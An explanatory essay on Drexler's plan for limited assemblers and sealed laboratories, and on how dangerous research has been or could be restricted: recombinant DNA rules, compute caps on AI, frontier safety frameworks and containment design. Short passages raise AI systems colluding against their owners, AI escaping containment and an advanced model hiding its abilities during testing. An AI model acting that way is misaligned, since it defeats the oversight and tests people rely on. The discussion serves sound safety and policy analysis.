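# Limiting the development of powerful technologies so that dangerous results can be studied safely

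## Where the proposal came from and what it says

Some technologies could do great harm before anyone has learned to defend against them. One way to handle such a technology is to limit what people may build in the open until defences exist, and to let them build and test the dangerous versions only inside sealed laboratories that nothing but information may leave. Biologists who study dangerous germs and companies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) already work under arrangements that resemble parts of this plan.

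The full version of the plan comes from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who wrote about machines the size of molecules. In *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers, Drexler (1986) predicted that such machines would transform manufacturing and medicine, and discussed at length how they might destroy life on Earth and what could prevent it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace fear of self-copying machines back to writers of the 1910s, but credit Drexler with the first discussion of procedures and safeguards for developing such machines at the molecular scale.

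### Assemblers and replicators

An assembler, in Drexler's sense, is a molecular machine that builds objects under program control by holding reactive molecules so that they bond where the program directs. Nobody has built one. The nearest thing in nature is the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins in living cells. Drexler expected engineers to begin with machines made of protein and progress to tougher, more versatile ones that could make computers, rocket engines and medical devices.

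A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself when it has raw materials and energy. Bacteria and computer worms are both replicators. An assembler with the right program and supplies could also copy itself, and for Drexler this was the source of both the wealth and the danger. In his illustration, a single machine floats in a bottle of chemicals and takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. The two machines make two more in the next 1,000 seconds, and the four make another four. After ten hours, the number of machines has doubled 36 times, to about 68 billion. If the chemicals never ran out, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

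A replicator in a bottle would stop copying itself when the chemicals ran out. Drexler worried about one that could feed outside the bottle. A tough artificial "bacterium" able to digest many kinds of organic matter would spread like pollen and outgrow natural bacteria until little of the living world remained. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

### Why there would be a dangerous interval

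Drexler started from the premise that competition will drive the development of assemblers. Each step towards them promises medical, military and commercial gains, so somebody will take it. Some organisation will get there first, and others will follow. Drexler called the first one the "leading force", though "leading developer" is plainer.

He did not expect the leading developer to lose control of its own machines. Engineers can give a replicator a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. They can also keep it from evolving by storing several copies of its instructions and adding mechanisms that repair errors. He noted that most computer programs fail after random changes, and that machines running on such programs would too. He considered theft and deliberate misuse the greater problem, because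 the developer would then face intelligent opponents.

The attacker has a head start because a dangerous replicator has to work in only one way, while a defence has to stop every replicator that an enemy might design. Drexler compared the replicator to a bacterium and the defence to an immune system, which is enormously more complicated. The defence would itself consist of molecular machines, so nobody could build it without assemblers. People must therefore contain the technology between the arrival of assemblers and the completion of a defence, while they learn to control it.

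Drexler expected attack to be easier than defence at first, but not for ever. His reasons were that cells have held off viruses for a billion years, though with many failures, and that a defender fights on home ground with larger reserves. If he was wrong, the rest of the plan has no purpose, because no amount of extra time would produce a defence.

### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

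Drexler proposed limited assemblers for the general public. A limited assembler makes only the products its designers programmed into it, and its owner cannot reprogram it without special tools made by assemblers. It does not copy itself, or does so only a fixed number of times. If nobody programs one to make nuclear weapons or dangerous replicators, none will make them. People could still have houses, cars and machines for repairing human cells at very low cost, and this abundance would reduce the moral pressure to release unrestricted assemblers at once.

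Scientists and engineers would need more than a fixed list of products, so Drexler imagined the sealed assembler laboratory, a computer accessory about the size of a thumb. The user sees a simulation of atoms on a screen and moves a simulated arm with a joystick. A computer in the base makes a real arm repeat the motions on real molecules and uses the results to correct its calculations. The working space is a sphere no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers, and the walls around it destroy everything inside if anyone tries to break in. Inside it, a user could build anything, including a voracious replicator. Drexler expected children and hobbyists, as well as professionals, to use these laboratories.

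A pause for review connects the two devices. Suppose a chemist invents a new material in a sealed laboratory and sends out the design while the sample stays inside. The material then undergoes a public safety review. If it passes, programmers add it to what limited assemblers can make. Drexler valued this gap between design and release because people would discover a deadly surprise while the material was still sealed in the laboratory.

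Neither device would be safe or useful enough without the other. With only limited assemblers, people could make only the products the first designers had thought of. Sealed laboratories alone would be riskier than they look, because designs for dangerous replicators can leave them as freely as harmless ones. Such a design does no harm while no machine outside can build it, but anyone outside with an unrestricted assembler could use it to make the replicator.

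### Why Drexler preferred this to a ban

In his next chapter Drexler considered ways to stop the research altogether and rejected each one. A scientist who refuses dangerous work leaves it to others. A democracy that outlaws the work lets another state, probably a more repressive one, take the lead. He found a worldwide treaty more promising, but thought it would be harder to negotiate and verify than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons require certain rare isotopes, so negotiators have something definite to prohibit, whereas biochemistry leads to molecular machines by small steps, each of them useful. Inspectors can also find a reactor more easily than a microscopic replicator or a piece of software. Enforcing a ban by conquest would require occupying hostile nuclear powers, then trusting the conqueror to restrain itself and to keep watch everywhere indefinitely. Drexler instead wanted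 critics of the technology to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay".

Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories are meant to provide that kind of delay. Research continues, and because many people can take part, work on defences moves faster than it would in a few secret institutes. People who already have cheap goods and a desktop laboratory have little reason to steal an unrestricted assembler or spend years developing one. A ban would leave both motives in place and probably strengthen them.

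The difficulty of inspection weakens Drexler's plan too. If nobody can tell whether a hidden workshop is close to building an assembler, nobody can tell whether a rival is respecting a limit on assemblers. Drexler relied instead on people having a motive to comply, and he admitted that this would not restrain everyone. He called the measures, along with a proposal to hide the records of how the first assemblers were developed, "no more than delaying tactics", because he expected the desire for power to drive some group to succeed eventually. He thought that only universal, totalitarian policing could prevent this indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent. The delay was meant to allow time to build what he called active shields, automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators in the open world.

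### The 1991 version

Drexler restated the plan in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. The earlier book offered tactics to a leading developer, but this one describes something closer to ordinary product regulation. It divides nanomachines into experimental devices, which stay inside sealed laboratories, and approved products, which have passed inspection. Special-purpose manufacturing systems can then make the approved products cheaply for anyone. Neither these products nor the limited assemblers that make them can copy themselves. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Peterson founded, keeps the book online.

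A glossary from the same period, the Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, defines the sealed laboratory most compactly, as a general-purpose assembler system in a container that exchanges only energy and information with its environment. The definition covers both the 1986 and 1991 versions. In 1986 the laboratory sat on the user's desk and relied on its walls for security. In the 1991 book a researcher in Texas runs experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine, so security also depends on the conduct of the laboratory's operator, who must keep customers' work confidential and satisfy regulators that nothing but information gets out.

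The authors also ranked the dangers more firmly, placing abuse well above accidents. A factory has no use for a replicator that can live in the wild, just as a motorist has no use for a car that forages for fuel in the forest, and such a machine would cost far more to design. They proposed a simple rule to keep replicators from running wild, which was never to make one that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel. Abuse has no such remedy, they reasoned, because if anyone could build anything, someone would eventually assemble a dangerous replicator from available designs, if only out of spite.

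The authors argued that regulators had to make dangerous work very difficult without making honest work so tedious that people did it in secret. They quote Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, who thought that self-replication was the capability that needed regulating and that devices without it called for no more than normal concern. The authors assumed that someone would one day escape the limits, and they saw the chief purpose of regulation as allowing time to develop protective systems, by far the hardest task the book describes.

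Drexler and his co-authors also argued that a moderately successful campaign to ban the technology would push research out of universities and into corporate and military laboratories. A more successful campaign would move the work into classified programmes, and an extremely successful one would leave only the programmes of the most repressive governments. They pointed out that by 1991 at least eight nations could launch satellites and at least seven had detonated nuclear devices, although countries with these technologies seldom gave them away. The figures suggest that a determined country can develop such technologies alone. They are weaker evidence that restriction achieves nothing, because seven nuclear powers in the 46 years after the first test is a slow spread, which is what Drexler's own plan was supposed to bring about.

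### What Drexler said about AI

In his chapter on dangers, Drexler treats AI and assemblers as equal threats, listing "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. He feared that a state with machines as workers and soldiers might discard most of its population, and he thought that falling a single day behind in a race with advanced AI could be fatal. However, his proposed sealed laboratory is only for assemblers.

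For AI, Drexler relied on general principles for building trustworthy systems from unreliable parts. One is redundancy, in which several components do the same job so that the failure of one does no harm. Because identical components share the same design mistakes, their designs should vary. Institutions such as courts and a free press can control other powerful institutions, and Drexler inferred that AI systems with varied designs could likewise control one another. The analogy makes the idea plausible but does little to show that it would work. Courts restrain governments partly because judges and ministers want different things, but AI systems with similar origins might not differ enough to catch each other's errors or to refuse to cooperate against their owners.

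There are two likely reasons why Drexler did not extend the sealed laboratory to AI. First, he wanted to use AI for defence. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they could put the equivalent of a million years of engineering into active shields in a year. Second, the laboratory's design suits AI badly. The laboratory is safe because only information can leave it, but an AI program is itself information. Drexler noted that AI software is intangible when he explained why inspectors could not enforce a ban, but he did not apply the point to containment.

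### Whether anyone could build an assembler

The best-known critic of the forecast was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers, which are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. He also said they would be too sticky, because an atom would often cling to the finger that carried it.

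Drexler and Smalley then debated the matter in letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without help. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the materials on which modern technology depends. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. In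 his last letter, Smalley denied that this was enough. He wrote that molecules pushed together by a robot arm will react, but mostly in the wrong way, and that mechanical positioning can probably steer very few reactions reliably.

Their real disagreement was about that last point, how many useful reactions positioning alone can control without a liquid or an enzyme. That is a question for experiment, and neither man had the experiments to answer it. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) claimed the exchange had shown that Smalley was refuting only absurd ideas from the popular press. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the subject in June 2015, spoke with five people who knew the field, including Drexler, and none suggested that the letters had settled whether the technology was feasible.

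Official reviews have not settled the question either. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported seeing no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature, though it gave the subject only a couple of pages. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied the subject in more depth in 2006. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations and recommended funding experiments, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that such systems might reach. Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgement at last. Open Philanthropy called it inconclusive, which is closer to what the committee wrote.

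Drexler has since revised the forecast. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), the notes of an interview by Nick Beckstead and Dario Amodei, records his view that the 1986 book used a less conservative standard of proof than his technical work of 1992. He also did not expect mature molecular factories within ten years, and none has appeared. He had already dropped the idea of tiny self-copying machines, saying in 2006 that they were unnecessary because a desktop-sized factory would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, he wished he had described such factories sooner, because he thought how people choose to use a powerful technology was a much greater danger than accidents.

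The revision removes much of the reason to fear an accident, but not the reason for a limit. A desktop factory could still make parts for more factories, and could produce weapons quickly and cheaply. When Open Philanthropy asked about that risk, Drexler suggested designing the factories so that they can make only a restricted range of products, excluding weapons. This applies the 1986 idea of the limited assembler to a larger system.

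### What survives if the physics does not

If Smalley was right, the thumb-sized laboratory cannot be built and grey goo of this kind will never threaten anyone. The argument about timing would still apply wherever an attack is easier to devise than a defence and people cannot develop the defence without handling the dangerous thing or something closely related to it. Vaccine research against a new virus is roughly such a case.

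Drexler's remedy also depends on two practical conditions. First, the barrier must enclose enough space for useful experiments, which was easy to promise for machines so small that millions could fit within the width of a hair. Second, people outside must be able to enjoy the benefits without having the means to do harm. This is possible for patients who receive a vaccine without the virus, and for people who own a limited assembler rather than an unlimited one. But some technologies are valuable because of the same ability that makes them dangerous. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in software is useful to defenders because it finds the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. Such a technology may have no harmless version to distribute while the study continues.

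## Choosing what to limit and where to draw the line

The safety of a limited assembler depends on what it can make, so somebody has to decide what to exclude. Drexler's examples, nuclear weapons and dangerous replicators, are easy choices. Choices about real technologies are rarely so clear, and the first is what kind of thing a rule should restrict. It can restrict a property of the finished product, a class of experiment, an input such as computing power, a measured ability, or a whole field of research. This decision affects how much harmless work the rule stops and when people can apply it. They can apply a rule about inputs before they build anything, but a rule about abilities requires a working system to test.

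### A property of the product

Drawing the line at self-replication, as Ralph Merkle does, would hardly hinder honest manufacturers. In the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a 1991 book, he explains that a factory has no use for a replicator that can live in the wild. Bacteria survive in the wild by making all twenty amino acids and many other compounds themselves. A factory supplies its machines with parts, and a machine that made its own would take longer, use more energy and produce more waste.

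In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took this argument further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Exponential manufacturing uses production systems that can rapidly and cheaply expand their own capacity. Early proposals had relied on tiny self-copying machines, but Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory full of molecular tools could do the job without them, and that such a factory need not be able to move about, feed on natural resources or mutate by small steps. A Foresight Institute press release that includes the paper's abstract, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), compares a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that because industry could do without free-living replicators, governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous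 one.

Banning a specific dangerous property, such as a machine's ability to copy itself, is the most attractive kind of limit when it is possible. Designers know from the start whether their machine can copy itself, and an inspector can check the plans for that ability. Almost nobody with an honest purpose gives up anything. These advantages depend on the dangerous property being different from the valuable one.

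The wording of a limit also affects which machines it covers. The Foresight Guidelines, which Merkle and others drafted in 1999 and 2000, forbid only replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They therefore allow a replicator that runs on an artificial fuel, which Merkle's original criterion would have regulated. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the guidelines' other conditions. Designers should encrypt a machine's instructions so that any copying error scrambles all of them, and replicating systems should leave an audit trail. Only people who have accepted the guidelines should have access to the development tools, but the end products should be available to everyone unless they threaten global security. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later.

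A rule about one property does nothing about dangers that lack it. Merkle believed that devices unable to replicate posed "no extraordinary problems", a test that a missile would pass. Phoenix and Drexler implicitly disagreed. They expected weapons to be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract money, and they thought the subject belonged with military competition and arms control. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* likewise concludes that such manufacturing would probably make new weapons substantially easier to develop. Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from strategic competition, and regulators who watched only for self-replication would overlook it too.

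### A class of experiment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Nobody knew what properties the new organisms would have, so biologists restricted experiments instead of writing rules about those properties. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of the work, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the pause.

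They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave the governing principle, which was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels:

- **Minimal risk.** Staff follow the normal practice of a clinical laboratory, with laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, and prompt disinfection.
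- **Low risk.** Nobody pipettes by mouth, only laboratory staff may enter, and work that could throw droplets into the air takes place in a safety cabinet.
- **Moderate risk.** Staff wear gloves for infectious material, filters protect the vacuum lines, and the room is kept at negative pressure so that air leaks in rather than out.
- **High risk.** Airlocks separate the laboratory from other areas, people shower on leaving, and equipment treats the exhaust air and waste to destroy organisms.

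The two upper levels also required bacteria and DNA carriers that grow poorly, or not at all, outside the laboratory.

The conference assigned experiments to levels mainly by the source of the DNA. Minimal containment was enough for moving genes between bacteria that already exchanged them in nature. DNA from warm-blooded animals required moderate containment, because it might include hidden viruses able to infect people. Making an established human germ resistant to useful antibiotics required moderate or high containment, depending on the germ. The conference also said that nobody should use the laboratories then available for experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with genes for toxins, or with more than ten litres of a culture able to make harmful products.

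The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, standard good practice, through P2 and P3, which required increasingly strict equipment and procedures, to P4, an isolated building or suite designed for maximum containment. The second scale, from EK1 to EK3, graded how unlikely the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, and its DNA carriers were to survive outside the laboratory. Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a level on both scales, so that if one barrier failed the other might hold. The table gives some requirements for experiments that used an unsorted mixture of fragments from an organism's DNA.

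| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

The first row was stricter than it looks because the NIH had not certified any EK3 system by January 1977. Anyone working with a mixture of DNA from adult primates therefore needed a P4 laboratory, and few existed. A containment rule can amount to a ban if hardly anyone has the required facilities.

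The great advantage of classifying experiments was that a biologist could look up the rule before starting work, without first finding out how dangerous the result would be. The drawback was that the classes were based on guesses. Berg and colleagues expected the first estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive" and warned that no classification could anticipate every situation. Eight years later, Talbot (1983) still described the risks as hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

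Politics also influenced where the line fell. An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference*, quotes Paul Berg, a co-chair of the meeting, telling his colleagues that others might impose standards on them if their recommendations looked self-serving. "We must start high and work down," he said. The strategy was sensible, but it makes the strictness of the first rules poor evidence of how dangerous the scientists believed the work to be. British experts faced the same uncertainty in 1976, and by Singer's account the guidelines they drew up prohibited no experiment outright.

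### An input

When a technology needs a large amount of something scarce, a regulator can limit the supply. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has proposed such a limit for AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent the creation of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and especially of systems far more capable than people. Developers currently make powerful AI by running enormous numbers of arithmetic steps on specialised chips. Researchers count these steps in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

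In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre suggests two adjustable caps. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into producing any AI model's output, counting the model's training, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed cap equals roughly 100,000 chips. He wrote that no one had yet used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system.

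Aguirre chooses to limit computation for practical reasons. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. Advanced chips are expensive, and so few companies can make them that a government knows where to look, although checking that rivals obey a cap raises other problems. Computation is also easier to measure than danger. But Aguirre acknowledges that it is only a proxy for what a system can do, which is itself only a proxy for the risk. He thinks a cap would have to be quite low to prevent every system capable of serious disruption.

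A fixed cap also weakens as methods improve. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a developer who uses the full 10²⁷ FLOP gets a result that would originally have taken 10²⁷ × *gᵗ* FLOP. If *g* is 3, the same cap allows 9 times as much effective training after two years, and regulators would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to keep the limit where it started. If *g* is 6, the cap allows 36 times as much, and they would have to lower it to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

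The factor of 3 comes from research on language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. A factor of 6 is just above this range and is best read as a pessimistic case. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 from work on image recognition, which would give about 6 times the effective training after two years. He says a cap would not be useful for long if the most capable systems improved at that rate. All these figures describe progress on particular tests, and the abilities that worry a regulator could improve faster or slower.

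The reporting rule, whose threshold is a hundredth of the cap, would weaken too. After a little over four years with a factor of 3, or about two and a half with a factor of 6, a developer could match the original cap without reporting anything. Regulators could lower both figures, but hardware is also getting cheaper. Aguirre cites an estimate that the cost of a given performance falls by about 30 per cent a year, halving in about two years. A cap low enough to keep its original effect would therefore apply to more and more ordinary computing, so regulators would have more people to monitor and face more objections about privacy. He concedes that governments may eventually have to replace the cap with rules based on risk or ability.

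### A measured ability

Several AI companies already use rules based on what a model can do. After a summit of governments and developers in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, that explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. These frameworks center on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company has to adopt stricter safeguards, and in stronger versions it has to stop until they are in place. Better algorithms don't weaken such a threshold, because it applies however little compute the developer needed to reach it.

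The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls its highest level "Critical". A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The level below, "High", covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

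Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Even if tests showed that a model without its safeguards gave significant help to well-resourced attackers, its developer could judge that the model had not crossed CB-2. Someone at the company that wants to sell the model has to decide how much help is enough to cross the threshold.

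The frameworks leave much to such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

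The scores should be read with care because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and a young industry will naturally compare poorly with aviation. But vague wording matters more for this kind of limit than for the others. Anyone with the records can check whether a training run used more than 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders cannot check whether a model's help would be "severe" unless someone has defined the word. The difference has legal consequences in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

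A more basic problem is that a developer can measure an ability only after building a system that might have it. By then the company has spent the money and has a strong reason to use the result. Aguirre calls it "a dangerous road" to build systems first and decide afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe, because a finished system can also leak or be stolen. An advanced model might also conceal its abilities during a test. An ability threshold therefore makes sense only if the untested model is already in containment, as a new material would be in Drexler's sealed laboratory. Aguirre's cap on computation avoids this problem because a developer can know before training whether a planned run would exceed it.

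### A whole field

A government that bans an entire field does not have to tell dangerous work from harmless work inside it. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for this approach in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, mainly because their products might copy themselves. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was for society to give up developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit the search for the knowledge behind them. His central claim, quoted on the Stanford University course website *Suggested Solutions*, is that "Truth cannot be the highest goal," so people must re-examine even their belief in open inquiry if unlimited development of knowledge puts everyone in danger of extinction.

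The same website quotes an objection from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought that only a totalitarian system could make people forgo technology in general. That is probably right, but Joy wanted people to give up only particular kinds, and the force of the objection depends on how widely the knowledge and equipment for those kinds have spread. In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) raised a different objection. They accepted that self-replication posed a serious challenge, but thought that predictions like Joy's suffered from tunnel vision. People who look only at the technology overlook how society redirects it, so they overestimate the threat and underestimate the available solutions.

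For Drexler's purposes, the main drawback of relinquishment is that it prevents the danger but also stops people studying the technology. If nobody may work on a technology, nobody learns to defend against it, so the first person to break the rule faces no defence. Joy would have to reply that the knowledge is too dangerous to have, even in a sealed laboratory.

Biologists have since made that argument about mirror bacteria, a much narrower target than a whole field. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise their targets partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop it. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, a paper in *Science* with 38 authors, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded that such an organism could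 cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants on a very large scale. Nobody had made one, and they thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody create one, even with engineered containment, unless compelling new evidence shows it would be safe.

This contradicts Drexler, who would have let anyone build even a voracious replicator behind good enough walls. The NIH had already departed from that principle in 1976. Singer reports that a P4 laboratory and weakened bacteria might well have contained the forbidden experiments, but that the possible harm if containment failed was too great to justify doing them. The argument is sound where a single escape would be irreversible and the organism offers little that people cannot get another way. Mirror bacteria seem to meet both conditions. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful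 as drugs, without making a living organism, and Adamala and colleagues did not ask them to stop. People can also study some defences with those molecules or with models, so some preparation can continue under the prohibition. AI would be a harder case, because developers want much of what makes an advanced system dangerous.

### How tight to make the rules

Someone also has to decide how strict a rule should be. The 1991 warning that people will work in secret if the rules are too tedious is a reason for loose ones. The book's nearest example was the drug industry, where companies had moved research abroad when American regulators slowed them down. This shows that strict national rules can push work to other countries, which is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that they lead people to work in secret.

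The history of recombinant DNA gives only limited support to the warning that strict rules drive work underground. The 1976 rules were deliberately strict, but according to the Congressional Research Service (1982) they bound only research funded by the NIH, so other researchers could easily have avoided them. Yet Singer reports that by January 1977 the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Defense had said that the guidelines would apply to the researchers they funded, and she expected most privately funded researchers to comply voluntarily. Scientists in the field had good reasons to cooperate, because they had led the discussion of safety, as Talbot notes, and the rules still allowed most of their experiments. However, the record cannot rule out that some experiments were kept secret.

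Loose rules, by contrast, can miss hazards because regulators tend to list the ones they already know. In the mid-1950s, millions of people received polio vaccine that contained SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Singer mentions this because biologists later wanted to use SV40 to carry DNA into cells. She wrote that nobody had yet found related harm in those who received the vaccine, but that was luck, since the exposure was accidental. AI companies have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most of them scored near zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already identified.

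The NIH found a partial answer by making its rules stricter where less was known. A mixture of all of an animal's DNA needed more containment than a single piece, because the mixture might include an unknown harmful gene. Researchers who purified one fragment to 99 per cent, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could lower the requirement by one step on either scale. For bird DNA, that meant P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1, instead of P3 with EK2. Researchers who found the rules too strict could loosen them by learning more about their material, which was a better option than working in secret. This gave no incentive to anyone who wanted to do harm. It also depended on biologists being able to examine a fragment of DNA and be fairly sure what it contained, which AI developers cannot yet do with a model.

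The 1991 division between experimental devices and approved products offers a simpler way to handle unknown hazards. Regulators would not need to list everything dangerous, because an unfamiliar device would stay in the sealed laboratory by default. The rules would be loose for experiments and tight for products, which would avoid much of the conflict between the two, provided that the laboratories keep their contents from escaping.

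## Building a laboratory that dangerous results cannot leave

A laboratory for studying unfamiliar devices protects people only if the devices cannot get out. Designers can surround a dangerous device with walls or build it so that it cannot survive outside them. A dangerous program instead needs a barrier that controls what it can exchange with other programs and with people.

### Walls

Drexler's laboratory of 1986 encloses its workspace in a ball of concentric layers. Fine wires carry power and signals through the layers, and nothing else crosses them. From the outside in, the layers are:

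1. Sensors cover the surface. If anyone removes or punctures them, they send a signal to a demolition charge further in.
2. A thick shell of diamond composite resists attack from outside and holds in the pressure when the charge burns. Its outer part is under tension and its inner part under compression, which helps it withstand a sudden push from within.
3. A layer of insulation protects the shell from the heat of the charge.
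4. The demolition charge is a hollow ball the size of a peppercorn, made of tiny blocks of metal and oxidiser with electric igniters among them. It burns in a fraction of a second and produces gas almost as hot as the surface of the Sun.
5. A smaller composite shell separates the charge from the workspace.
6. A second set of sensors surrounds the workspace and can also set off the charge, in case something tries to get out.
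7. The hair-wide workspace lies at the centre.

The walls only have to withstand an attack until the charge has burned, after which nothing dangerous is left to escape. Drexler gave each set of sensors many overlapping layers, so that one layer could make up for flaws in another. The user would lose only an experiment and a cheap laboratory to a false alarm, so designers could make the sensors very sensitive.

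People, air, water, waste and samples all cross the walls of a maximum-containment biological laboratory, and each needs its own barrier, such as the airlocks and treated exhaust air of Asilomar's highest containment level. Scientists either work through gloves fixed to a gas-tight cabinet or wear full-body suits with an air supply. The pressure is higher inside the suit than in the room, so air leaks outwards if the suit tears. Equipment leaves through a steriliser with a door at each end and a lock that keeps both doors from being open at once.

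No such building burns its contents at the first sign of a leak, because people may be inside. The staff have to notice the fault, stop work and repair it. Drexler's laboratory has nobody in it, so he could use a much harsher remedy.

### Why small things are easier to hold

Drexler's design also takes advantage of how small its contents are. A ball one centimetre across has a million times the volume of a workspace a tenth of a millimetre across, so designers can surround the workspace with thick protection and still fit the result on a desk. Giving a room ten metres wide the same proportion of protection would require a structure a kilometre wide.

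Speed also helps with containment, because an electrical signal crosses a centimetre in about a ten-billionth of a second, much faster than a device could cut through solid material to escape. Heat also destroys small things quickly, because the time it takes to spread through an object grows with the square of the object's width. In many ordinary materials, heat takes roughly a hundredth of a second to spread through something as wide as a hair, but a million times longer, or nearly three hours, to spread through something a thousand times wider.

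This is ordinary physics, and the walls would have the advantage whatever was inside them. But only assemblers could build Drexler's laboratory, so the leading developer would have to make the first assemblers without it, when people understood them least. Until the laboratory was built, the developer would need conventional laboratories and machines that could not survive outside them.

### Building in dependence

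Drexler's copy counter and artificial "vitamin" are barriers of this kind. If the count starts at 20 and falls by one each time the population doubles, copying stops at 2²⁰ machines, or about a million. Each machine has to pass its remaining count to its copies, because copying would never stop if every new machine started again at 20. An escaped replicator that needed the vitamin would stop copying itself once it used up the supply it carried.

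*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds a "broadcast architecture", in which a machine carries no program and receives its instructions from a transmitter. Freitas and Merkle thought this would virtually eliminate copying outside a very artificial setting. They also wanted designs that could not evolve and that used raw materials such as acetylene or butane, which would keep the machines from competing with living things for food. None of this has been tested, because nobody has built such a machine.

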